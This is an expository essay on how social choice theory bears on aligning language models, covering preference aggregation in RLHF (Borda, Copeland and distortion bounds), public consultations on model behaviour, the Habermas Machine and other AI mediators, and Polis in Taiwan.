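Suppose 100 annotators rank three pieces of advice about the friend: report him, talk to him first, or ignore it.

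| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Report | Talk | Ignore |
| 25 | Talk | Ignore | Report |
| 15 | Ignore | Talk | Report |

Sixty of the 100 annotators think reporting is the best advice. But "talk" wins the Borda count with 125 points, against 120 for "report" and 55 for "ignore", because nobody ranks it last. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these rankings, with "ignore" fixed at 0, gives "talk" a reward of about 1.01 and "report" about 0.93. The fitted formula predicts that 52 per cent of annotators prefer "talk" to "report", but only 40 per cent do. It also overestimates how often "report" beats "ignore", and the two errors cancel out in the total number of wins it predicts for "report".

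Optimisation can magnify even a gap of 0.07. If the model was originally equally likely to give either piece of advice, it will end up giving "talk" about twice as often as "report" when s is 10, and about 36 times as often when s is 50.

One can defend this result, since forty annotators think that reporting is the worst advice of the three, and a compromise that everybody can live with may be better than a narrow majority's favourite. The classic complaint about Borda's rule, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The theorem describes an ideal case, and developers also train chatbots directly for caution, so this tendency may not explain the cautious advice that chatbots often give.

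### Majority labels and near-duplicates

Before fitting the reward model, many developers collect several opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, on the assumption that the minority's votes are errors. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. The scores now follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. "Report" beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, so it comes first. In the vote on the bypass, someone who took this step to clean the data would have unknowingly changed the winner from route Y to route X.

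The verdict can also depend on which answers the annotators see. Suppose the developers add a second version of "report" that differs only in wording, and the annotators split evenly between the two versions. Against a random rival, each version of "report" now wins 57 per cent of the time and "talk" wins 55 per cent, so "report" takes the lead even though no annotator has changed their mind. This can happen because the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition.

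A language model tends to express the same few answers in many different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy, devised by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-identical answers then share the weight that one of them would have had. Somebody still has to decide what counts as close. "Report him" and "report him anonymously" are similar sentences, but some people would see an important moral difference between them.

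### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons, like rankings, do not show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 20 people in 100 value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 80 value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A's average value is then 0.20 and B's is 0.08. Suppose also that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β determines how reliably they pick the answer they value more. If β is 5 for everyone, the 20 pick A 99 per cent of the time and the 80 pick B 62 per cent of the time. A and B therefore each win about half of the comparisons, and the totals do not show that A's average value is two and a half times B's.

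Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss as distortion. They divide the highest average utility that a model could have achieved by the average utility that the trained model does achieve, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. They proved that when each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

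(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

however many people take part. This comes to 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5, and for large β it is roughly β/2. The proof hides one answer like A among a great many like B, in such a way that every pair splits evenly and only luck could find it.

RLHF has a worse guarantee. If the developers don't limit how far training on the scores can move the model from its original behaviour, the model ends up always giving the Borda winner. Its distortion can then reach about β when β is large, though it never exceeds the square of the expression above. That square is 6.4 when β is 5.

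With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the loss in average utility can grow exponentially in β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most people love answer C, like A slightly and see no value in B, while a tiny minority loves B. Annotators nearly always see A or B paired with C. Hardly anybody picks A over C, so the few people who love B are enough to give it a higher reward than A, even though A has a far higher average utility. The model could avoid the problem by giving C. But if the original model almost never gives C, the penalty keeps the trained model from doing so, and training pushes it from A towards B.

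Haghtalab later replied to this result with Oko, Ulichney and others in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which argues that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the original model gives. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In what they call a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times a measure of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, it grows only in proportion to β, as the unavoidable loss does.

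This is good news for RLHF, and developers can act on it by collecting comparisons of answers that the model would really give. The theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* puts RLHF within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee from such comparisons, but if β is 5, even that best method may deliver well under half of the achievable utility. A lay summary of the paper therefore goes further than the theorem when it says that the resulting model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one.

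Developers who would rather give priority to the worst off than maximise average utility face a further obstacle. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each annotator is not enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Two comparisons from each would be enough under fairly mild conditions. Asking for a second comparison seems a small change that would improve any system meant to handle disputes about values, where this distinction matters a great deal.

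### Lotteries over answers

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two versions of the language model, rather than giving each answer a single score. Each version tries to write answers that people prefer to the other's, and training aims for a version that no rival can beat on average. For one question with a fixed list of answers, this version follows a maximal lottery, the rule that Fishburn studied. When judgments form a cycle, as the three doctors' do, the model therefore varies its answer instead of always favouring one principle. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without a penalty for drifting.

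The maximal lottery is not necessarily fairer. In the example of the cheating friend, "report" beats both other answers head to head, so the lottery always selects it. The 40 annotators who rank it last get their worst outcome every time, and the compromise that nobody ranks last is never chosen. When majority preferences form a cycle, two people who ask the same question may get opposite verdicts by chance, which is acceptable for a restaurant recommendation but awkward for an arbiter. Near-copies of an answer can also affect the lottery, although exact copies do not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that some of the work connecting these alternative methods to social choice is not yet settled practice.

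A guarantee about the average person also leaves room for a minority to do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the minimum distortion to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, by letting the model answer members of different groups differently. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning. The method helps less when everyone must share one outcome, as with the town's bypass.

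### Rules that withstand lying

Annotators, like voters, can gain by misreporting their views. If six of the 60 who favour "report" pretended to prefer "ignore" to "talk", "talk" would fall to 119 points and "report" would win.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules under which nobody can gain in this way. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of an answer. One family of rules takes a separate vote on every choice the model will face and counts only which side each person is on, so exaggerating achieves nothing. Another is random dictatorship, which is equivalent to drawing one person's ballot at random and following it. A single model can give each person the same welfare as the random draw would on average, so developers would not need to train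 one model per person.

Both rules have drawbacks. Counting only which side people take ignores how much they care. Voting on each question separately could also produce a model whose judgments contradict each other, as the majority's did in List and Pettit's court. Random dictatorship avoids this by following one consistent person, but that person's ideas may be monstrous. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, but somebody has to set the limit.

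### Unanimity and the choice of data

RLHF respects unanimous agreement in the idealised case, where the reward model can score each answer independently. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Ge and colleagues showed earlier that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

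Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example in which a reward model ranks two answers in the opposite order from the only annotator it was trained on. The model scores answers by weighting two features, which we can call detail and kindness. The annotator cares mostly about kindness. Answer A is far more detailed than B or C, and the annotator prefers it to both. B and C are nearly the same, but C is slightly kinder and B slightly more detailed, so the annotator prefers C to B. If the total size of the weights is limited, the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail, because that predicts the two comparisons with A most confidently. The reward model then ranks B above C. With several annotators, their disagreements can limit the weights in much the same way.

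The same thing can happen when the "voters" are written principles, as in constitutional AI. An answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward. Hollender and Kraiczy found that more flexible reward models do not remove the problem, at least for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with limits on their weights. For the simplest reward models, and under idealised assumptions, unanimity can be restored by choosing comparisons that cover every direction of difference between answers evenly, with differences of equal size. Even then, the reward model can fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking. Their remedy changes only the data and keeps the usual training method, which makes it easier to adopt, but nobody yet knows how closely real data could meet its conditions.

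### Asking the public for principles

Some developers have tried to settle these conflicts explicitly by asking the public how a model should behave. In Collective Constitutional AI (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues used public input to align a language model. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation about the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual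 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure has limitations. OpenAI chose the requests. The model that applied the document had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' views. Participants also had to be able to read English.

OpenAI tried two methods for turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model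 Spec Update* (2025) reports that the guidelines on generating political content were among those that changed.

The public's views changed the document, but OpenAI decided which of them to adopt. One of its reasons was that a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, a risk that a person judging one answer at a time might not consider. The company focused on preferences that participants shared, and acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone where they disagreed. It did not ask participants whether they endorsed the final wording.

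A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. Participants had written the criteria themselves or rated them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In the full version, an answer earns points for each criterion it meets, equal to the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average is therefore worth 10 points, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated at 10. This aggregation rule is as debatable as Borda's, but anyone can read it and object.

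A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted the relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion, though it requires the answer to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues say the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

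Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores by having 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the ranking of the crowd as a whole more often, on about three-quarters of pairs. The researchers calculated that ranking by averaging the position each person gave to each answer, which is the Borda count again. They have released the data, so others can apply a different rule and see which answers change places.

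## Can an AI mediator write a statement that opponents will endorse?

A reward model can score a text separately for each person instead of giving it one score for all readers. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained such models to predict, from a person's opinion, how much that person will agree with a given text. A computer can then draft several statements for a group of opponents, use the model to estimate how each member would react to each draft, and choose one that most of them might accept.

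### A forerunner with adjustable fairness

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built an early AI mediator, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. A total of 3,211 people in the UK took part in small groups. Each member wrote a short opinion on a political question, and the language model Chinchilla then wrote 16 possible statements. The researchers had trained Chinchilla further on drafts that earlier participants rated highly. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and the system showed the group the draft with the best combined score.

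One question was whether to lower road speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits, to reduce pollution and save fuel and lives. Two others thought the limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The statement called current limits appropriate, recommended stricter enforcement near schools, and proposed teaching people how driving fast affects fuel use and pollution. It rejected the first participant's position but included some of their reasons.

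To combine the predicted scores u₁, …, uₙ, Bakker and colleagues used a formula with an adjustable setting α:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, this is the plain average, which is the utilitarian choice. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. The researchers call that extreme Rawlsian, because Rawls argued for giving priority to whoever is worst off. When α is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and the nth root of the product of the n scores replaces it. Suppose the model expects four people to rate one draft 7, 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and a second draft 5 each. The averages are 5.5 and 5, so the utilitarian setting selects the first draft, despite the rating of 1. The Rawlsian setting selects the second, because its lowest score is 5 rather than 1. Setting α to 1 also selects the second, because the first draft scores only 4.3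 by that formula and the second scores 5.

The researchers tested all three settings on real groups and found no reliable difference. In the only comparison that clearly departed from chance, drafts chosen for the highest average did better with the most dissatisfied member than drafts chosen to please that member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with a high average already tended to please dissenters. The 16 drafts, all from one model, may also have been too similar for the setting to matter, or the predictions may have been too rough. Whatever the reason, a drafter can look for a text that does well under several rules at once, which was not possible in the bypass vote, where the routes were fixed and the choice of rule decided the outcome.

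More than 70 per cent of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a language model that had only received instructions. In 65 per cent of cases, they also preferred their favourite statement from the system to their favourite opinion by another member of the group. That result is less impressive, because nobody had written those opinions as compromises. About half the questions had not divided the group to begin with. On those that had, everyone agreed, at least mildly, with one or more of the system's statements 41 per cent of the time.

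The researchers also checked whether the statements reflected the group's own views or were just generally agreeable. They withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. Those members rated their agreement with the statements 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than members whose opinions the model had seen, but rated the statements' quality about the same.

### Sixteen drafts and a simulated election

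The Habermas Machine followed in *Science* two years later. Its name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, worked with 5,734 participants from the UK, usually in groups of five. For each question, the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

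1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A version of Chinchilla drafts 16 group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements for the group to consider.
5. The members rate and rank these statements, and the program applies the same voting rule to their real rankings.
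6. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques, together with the original opinions, to write revised statements, which the members rank in turn.
7. The members choose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

They never speak to each other. Tessler and colleagues compare the machine to a mediator who meets each party separately before making a proposal.

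Switching from scores to rankings removed the assumption that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues needed that assumption to average predicted scores, but Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that scores may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

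The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs. An option that beats every other head to head wins, so the method would have chosen route X for the bypass. When majorities form a cycle, the method gives larger majorities priority over smaller ones. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. C beats A directly with 4 votes, but A also beats C through B. That chain is as strong as its smallest majority, which has 5 votes, so A ranks above C and wins. The three doctors' majorities were all two to one, so the method returns a three-way tie.

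The method also prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting the vote, which is useful when one language model writes all the candidates. This avoids the problem that a second version of "report him" caused under the Borda count.

In a letter that Pearce quotes in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg point out that voting rules other than Schulze's, or different model settings, would select other statements. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they also suspect that participants' trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of such design choices. The 2022 results suggest that people might have endorsed the winner under another rule about as strongly, though it could have been a different statement.

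The simulated election does most of the work. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that predicting and counting the votes was the part most responsible for high endorsement, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay when the group preferred their text. In each round, which had no critique stage, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

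That is a real but modest advantage over motivated amateurs, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Its statements still received more endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's personal opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's abstract says that participants rated the machine's statements as more "unbiased", but the outside judges' ratings support this only in the sense that the statements seemed less influenced by the writer's own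 opinion.

The machine's clearest advantage is speed. It wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

The critique stage also helped. In the three main experiments, which covered 1,047 discussions, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the later statements came from a version of the machine that had not received them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that took account of the critiques.

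### Do people change their minds?

Before and after each session, participants said how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high" on each question. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger. A group split three to two scores 20 points, one split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

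Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. Agreement rises by 40 points when one person changes sides and turns a three–two split into a four–one split, so the average gain is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In one of the three main experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, and the other two showed similar shifts.

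In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statements, and their group agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that exposure to other views does not explain the effect of mediation. The critiques could also explain the difference, because these people skipped the critique stage and criticising a text may itself make people think. But groups with human mediators skipped that stage too, and when such a group preferred the human's statement, its members' views converged about as much as they did with the AI mediator. This makes the critiques a less likely explanation and suggests that a good compromise text has this effect whoever writes it.

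Reading other people's opinions is also a weak substitute for talking to them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups held live discussions after different kinds of preparation. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank in every condition, by 0.56 among people who had prepared with an AI system and by 0.37 in the condition that converged least. The Habermas Machine did better than an exchange of written opinions, but its experiments did not compare it with ordinary conversation.

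In surveys after each discussion, participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion 30 per cent of the time and not changing their view 60 per cent of the time. Yet in two-thirds of cases they said that the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than what they had originally written. Because 60 per cent and two-thirds add up to about 127 per cent, people must have favoured the group's statement over their own while reporting no change of view in at least a quarter of cases.

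### How much weight does the minority get?

A mediator could win high approval by giving the majority what it wants. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a text into 768 numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. They converted one sentence that agreed with the position and one that rejected it, drew a line between the two, and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. Ninety-six per cent of the statements fell between the group's own opinions.

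They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. If the majority's opinions were all at 1 on the line and the minority's all at 0, the first statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. The first statements seem to have leaned towards the majority, and the revisions to have moved some way towards the minority after it objected. Since members generally preferred the revised statements, this shift did not lose much support.

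The line is a rough measure. An opinion's position on it had a correlation of 0.64 with its writer's rating, which leaves more than half of the variation in ratings unexplained. The line also measures only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so a statement could be in exactly the right place and still leave out the minority's best argument.

Despite the extra weight for minorities, the majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority. Some members may have found the majority's reasons better, or been uncomfortable being the only one who disagreed, but the experiments can't separate these explanations.

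### Nine questions for 200 people

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a final test, the researchers recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members for citizens' assemblies. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert witnesses and no stage for establishing the facts.

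Group agreement rose again. Because all the groups had the same questions, Tessler and colleagues could also ask whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found evidence of this on five of the nine:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
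| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum (p < 0.001 for both) and weaker for the other three, which passed only the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing nine questions at that threshold would produce about 0.5 false positives on average by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all five shifts, though it could explain one of the weaker ones. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

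If many separate groups reason their way to the same conclusion, that may support Habermas, or it may reflect a slant in the machine they all used. The researchers tested for a slant by calculating, for each group, the share of statements on the "agree" side of the group's middle opinion. Groups that received more of these statements did not move significantly further towards agreeing (p = 0.15).

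This test relies on differences between groups, so if the machine had slanted its statements about prisons equally for everyone, there would be little difference to detect, even if the slant had moved them all. The test also uses the same line between yes and no, so it would miss a statement that took a middle position but gave one side better arguments. A result of this kind can't establish the claim in the paper's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

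The pattern of results is somewhat reassuring, because a machine with a simple left-wing slant might well increase support for admitting asylum seekers but would be less likely to increase support for national pride. A better test would give a second assembly the same nine questions without the machine. People who spend fifteen minutes thinking about prisons may tend to become less keen on them anyway, much as people moderated their views in the Socratic dialogues.

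### Agreeing on a text

People who endorse the same statement can still disagree about particular cases. According to the statement about speed limits, current limits were appropriate and there should be more enforcement near schools. Two people could agree with that but disagree about whether a particular school should have a 20-mile-an-hour zone. A council that adopted the statement would still have to settle that disagreement.

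The Habermas Machine experiments measured endorsement by asking participants to rate how much they personally agreed with a statement. The ratings had no consequences, so nobody had to live with a policy they had endorsed. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view, and that members may endorse it because they think the process was fair. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate could probably all endorse an accurate description of their disagreement.

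This raises the suspicion that the machine succeeds by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, investigated it with the machine's own statements on eight political topics. They measured ambiguity by taking a list of concrete cases and asking many raters whether a text permits each one. If x is the share of judgements that it does, the disagreement about that case is

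4x(1 − x),

which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, 0.64 when they split 80 to 20, and 1 when they split evenly. The ambiguity of the text is its average disagreement over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues expected vaguer texts to win broader support by postponing disagreement. They looked only at groups whose members started on different sides, and found that vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness seems to have made support less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. The researchers also found no reliable link between vagueness and support from both camps in four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria.

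A language model simulated the raters in this study. On a separate set of 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores correlated at only 0.48 with real people's scores, and the researchers did not repeat that check on the Habermas Machine's statements. The measure is also purely relative, so it can show that the machine's vaguer statements did no better than its more precise ones, but not whether all of them are too vague to govern by.

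### Conditions of the experiments

A language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples. The researchers kept about 5,500 after removing those that were unclear or seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. This was a reasonable precaution with paid volunteers, but it limited the results to topics people could discuss politely. Brexit was among the more bitter topics, and nobody changed their position on it.

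The machine does not check facts or keep people on topic. Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. If five of the Republicans who believed that fraud decided the 2020 election had used it, the statement they all endorsed could have included that belief. Tessler and colleagues therefore want any real use to be part of a larger process with a balanced choice of participants, and they mention expert testimony as a safeguard that such processes use.

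The groups in these experiments had no more than about five people. The researchers argue that the method could serve hundreds, since newer language models can process a thousand opinions at once. Each person would still need the same time to write a 65-word opinion and a critique, which is why *Habermolt* (2026) proposes sending AI delegates instead. A larger group would also contain more kinds of minority, and it is unclear whether a 126-word statement could represent them fairly.

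The experiments measured views on the issues immediately after the session, so they don't show how long the changes lasted or whether members thought better of each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the study in the computing magazine CACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who meet only through a mediator lose the chance to build relationships.

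Some of these limits come from the technology of 2023 rather than from the idea itself. Chinchilla was already an old model when the paper appeared. With its special training, it still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions, and the researchers expected the same training to improve a newer model's results further. Today's models are far more capable, so such a system could probably now score above 56 per cent against the same amateurs.

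### Mediation in harder disputes

In 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* still found relatively little experimental work on whether language models help people deliberate. Two later projects tried AI mediation with people who had more reason to be angry, though neither used the Habermas Machine.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, simulated a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund, the seller refuses, and each has posted a nasty review of the other. A language model always played the buyer and 164 people played the seller, with an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped the parties find deals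 that were good for both, but this result was only marginally significant.

Such deals exist because the parties care about different things. A buyer who mainly wants the money and a seller who mainly wants the bad review gone can both get most of what they want. The jersey dispute is therefore more like Carla and Dan's choice between skiing and snorkelling than like Emma and Fred's dispute about charity. It is hard to see what Fred could offer Emma in exchange for a duty. The calming effect might still carry over to disputes about values, since people get angry in those too.

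Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a case with much higher stakes. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues and then a joint one. Participants wrote statements anonymously and voted on each other's. An algorithm searched for statements with support on every side, mainly by scoring each one by the percentage who agreed with it in the group that liked it least. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one side and 40 per cent of the other would score 40, below a statement supported by 70 and 65 per cent, which would score 65. This applies the Rawlsian setting from the 2022 study to whole groups instead of individuals.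 A language model then combined the best statements into clearer ones, human experts reviewed these, and the participants voted again.

The result was ten joint statements, five addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side supported every one. This agreement between people caught up in a violent conflict goes well beyond anything in the British experiments.

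Konya and colleagues call their work a case study and could make few controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much the algorithm and the language model added to what good human facilitators would have achieved. The participants also already worked in peacebuilding, although the war had strained relations even among them. The process searched for statements that both sides already supported and set the others aside. The 84 per cent vote for the statements it kept is good evidence that the two sides did share common ground, but it does not show how much they agree on compared with what they still dispute.

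## Can AI systems help if they do not try to settle the dispute?

A statement that everyone can endorse leaves out whatever they still disagree about. Some AI systems instead describe the disagreement or help people discuss it, and leave the decision to the people involved. Whether participants endorse the output is a poor test of such systems, because an accurate description of a dispute has to include views that most participants reject.

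### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis, also written Pol.is, is open-source software for consulting the public online. An organiser writes short statements about an issue. Participants see them one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. Nobody can reply to a statement.

The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers. It finds the two directions in which these rows differ most and plots each person as a point on a flat map. It then groups the points by assigning each to the nearest group centre, moving every centre to the middle of its group, and repeating both steps. People who vote alike end up in the same group, whatever their party or age.

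To find statements with support across the groups, Polis estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, which created Polis, explains that this is the number of agreements plus 1, divided by the number of votes plus 2. The software then multiplies the groups' probabilities, so a large group can't push a statement to the top by itself. Suppose a group of 80 people and a group of 20 all vote. If 78 of the 80 and 2 of the 20 agree with a statement, it has 80 per cent support overall, but its score is only 0.96 × 0.14, or about 0.13. A statement that 56 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 agree with has 70 per cent support and a score of about 0.47.

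### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis concerned UberX, a ride service that Taiwan's taxi operators considered illegal. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), three ministries asked a consultation project called vTaiwan to address the issue in 2015. The voting lasted four weeks. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants, while the *vTaiwan project (info) page* by g0v, the network of programmers that launched vTaiwan, reports more than 4,000.

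Two opposing camps appeared on the map at first, but as more people voted, several statements gained support in both. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run the process, said the consensus was that Uber must pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. These points helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015 with Uber, the ministries and taxi groups. The organisers asked each party in turn whether it would compromise, according to a transcript on SayIt, an online archive. Uber eventually promised to give the government its insurance terms.

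The dispute continued for years. Tang later said that UberX had not yet kept its promises. In August 2016, the Taipei Times (2016) reported that taxi operators wanted the government to make Uber withdraw its investment from Taiwan. That December, according to the Taipei Times, the transport ministry was backing fines of up to NT$25 million, about US$780,000. Uber later restarted through rental-car companies, under what Uber's *Service Continues* calls a fully legal model. The ministry then proposed changing the rental-car rules, and Uber complained that the new consultation excluded Uber, drivers and customers.

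The consultation found terms that people in both camps accepted, and officials used them, but it did not make Uber comply. It is also hard to separate the software's contribution from that of the meetings. *Conversation Networks* (2025) argues that facilitated discussions before and after the voting are as vital to vTaiwan as the voting itself, because they produce good statements and turn the shared ones into policy. By g0v's own count, vTaiwan had discussed 26 cases by February 2018, and 80 per cent had led to decisive government action, though the government might have acted on some of them anyway.

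The map also left the parties free to interpret the remaining disagreement. In its analysis of the votes, Uber noted that 81 per cent of people who had used its service agreed with a statement about safety, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not. It attributed part of the gap to non-users' misunderstandings and decided to publicise its safety features. A taxi driver could equally have argued that people willing to ride with Uber were already less worried about safety.

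### How many camps are there?

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis consultations and found that the number of groups depends partly on the software. People often report that number as a fact about the public. Polis always divides participants into two to five groups, even if the public has no distinct camps. It also updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the order of the votes can affect the groups. Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch for 112 consultations, keeping the other settings the same. He got the same number of groups as Polis in 70, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He does not claim that his numbers are better.

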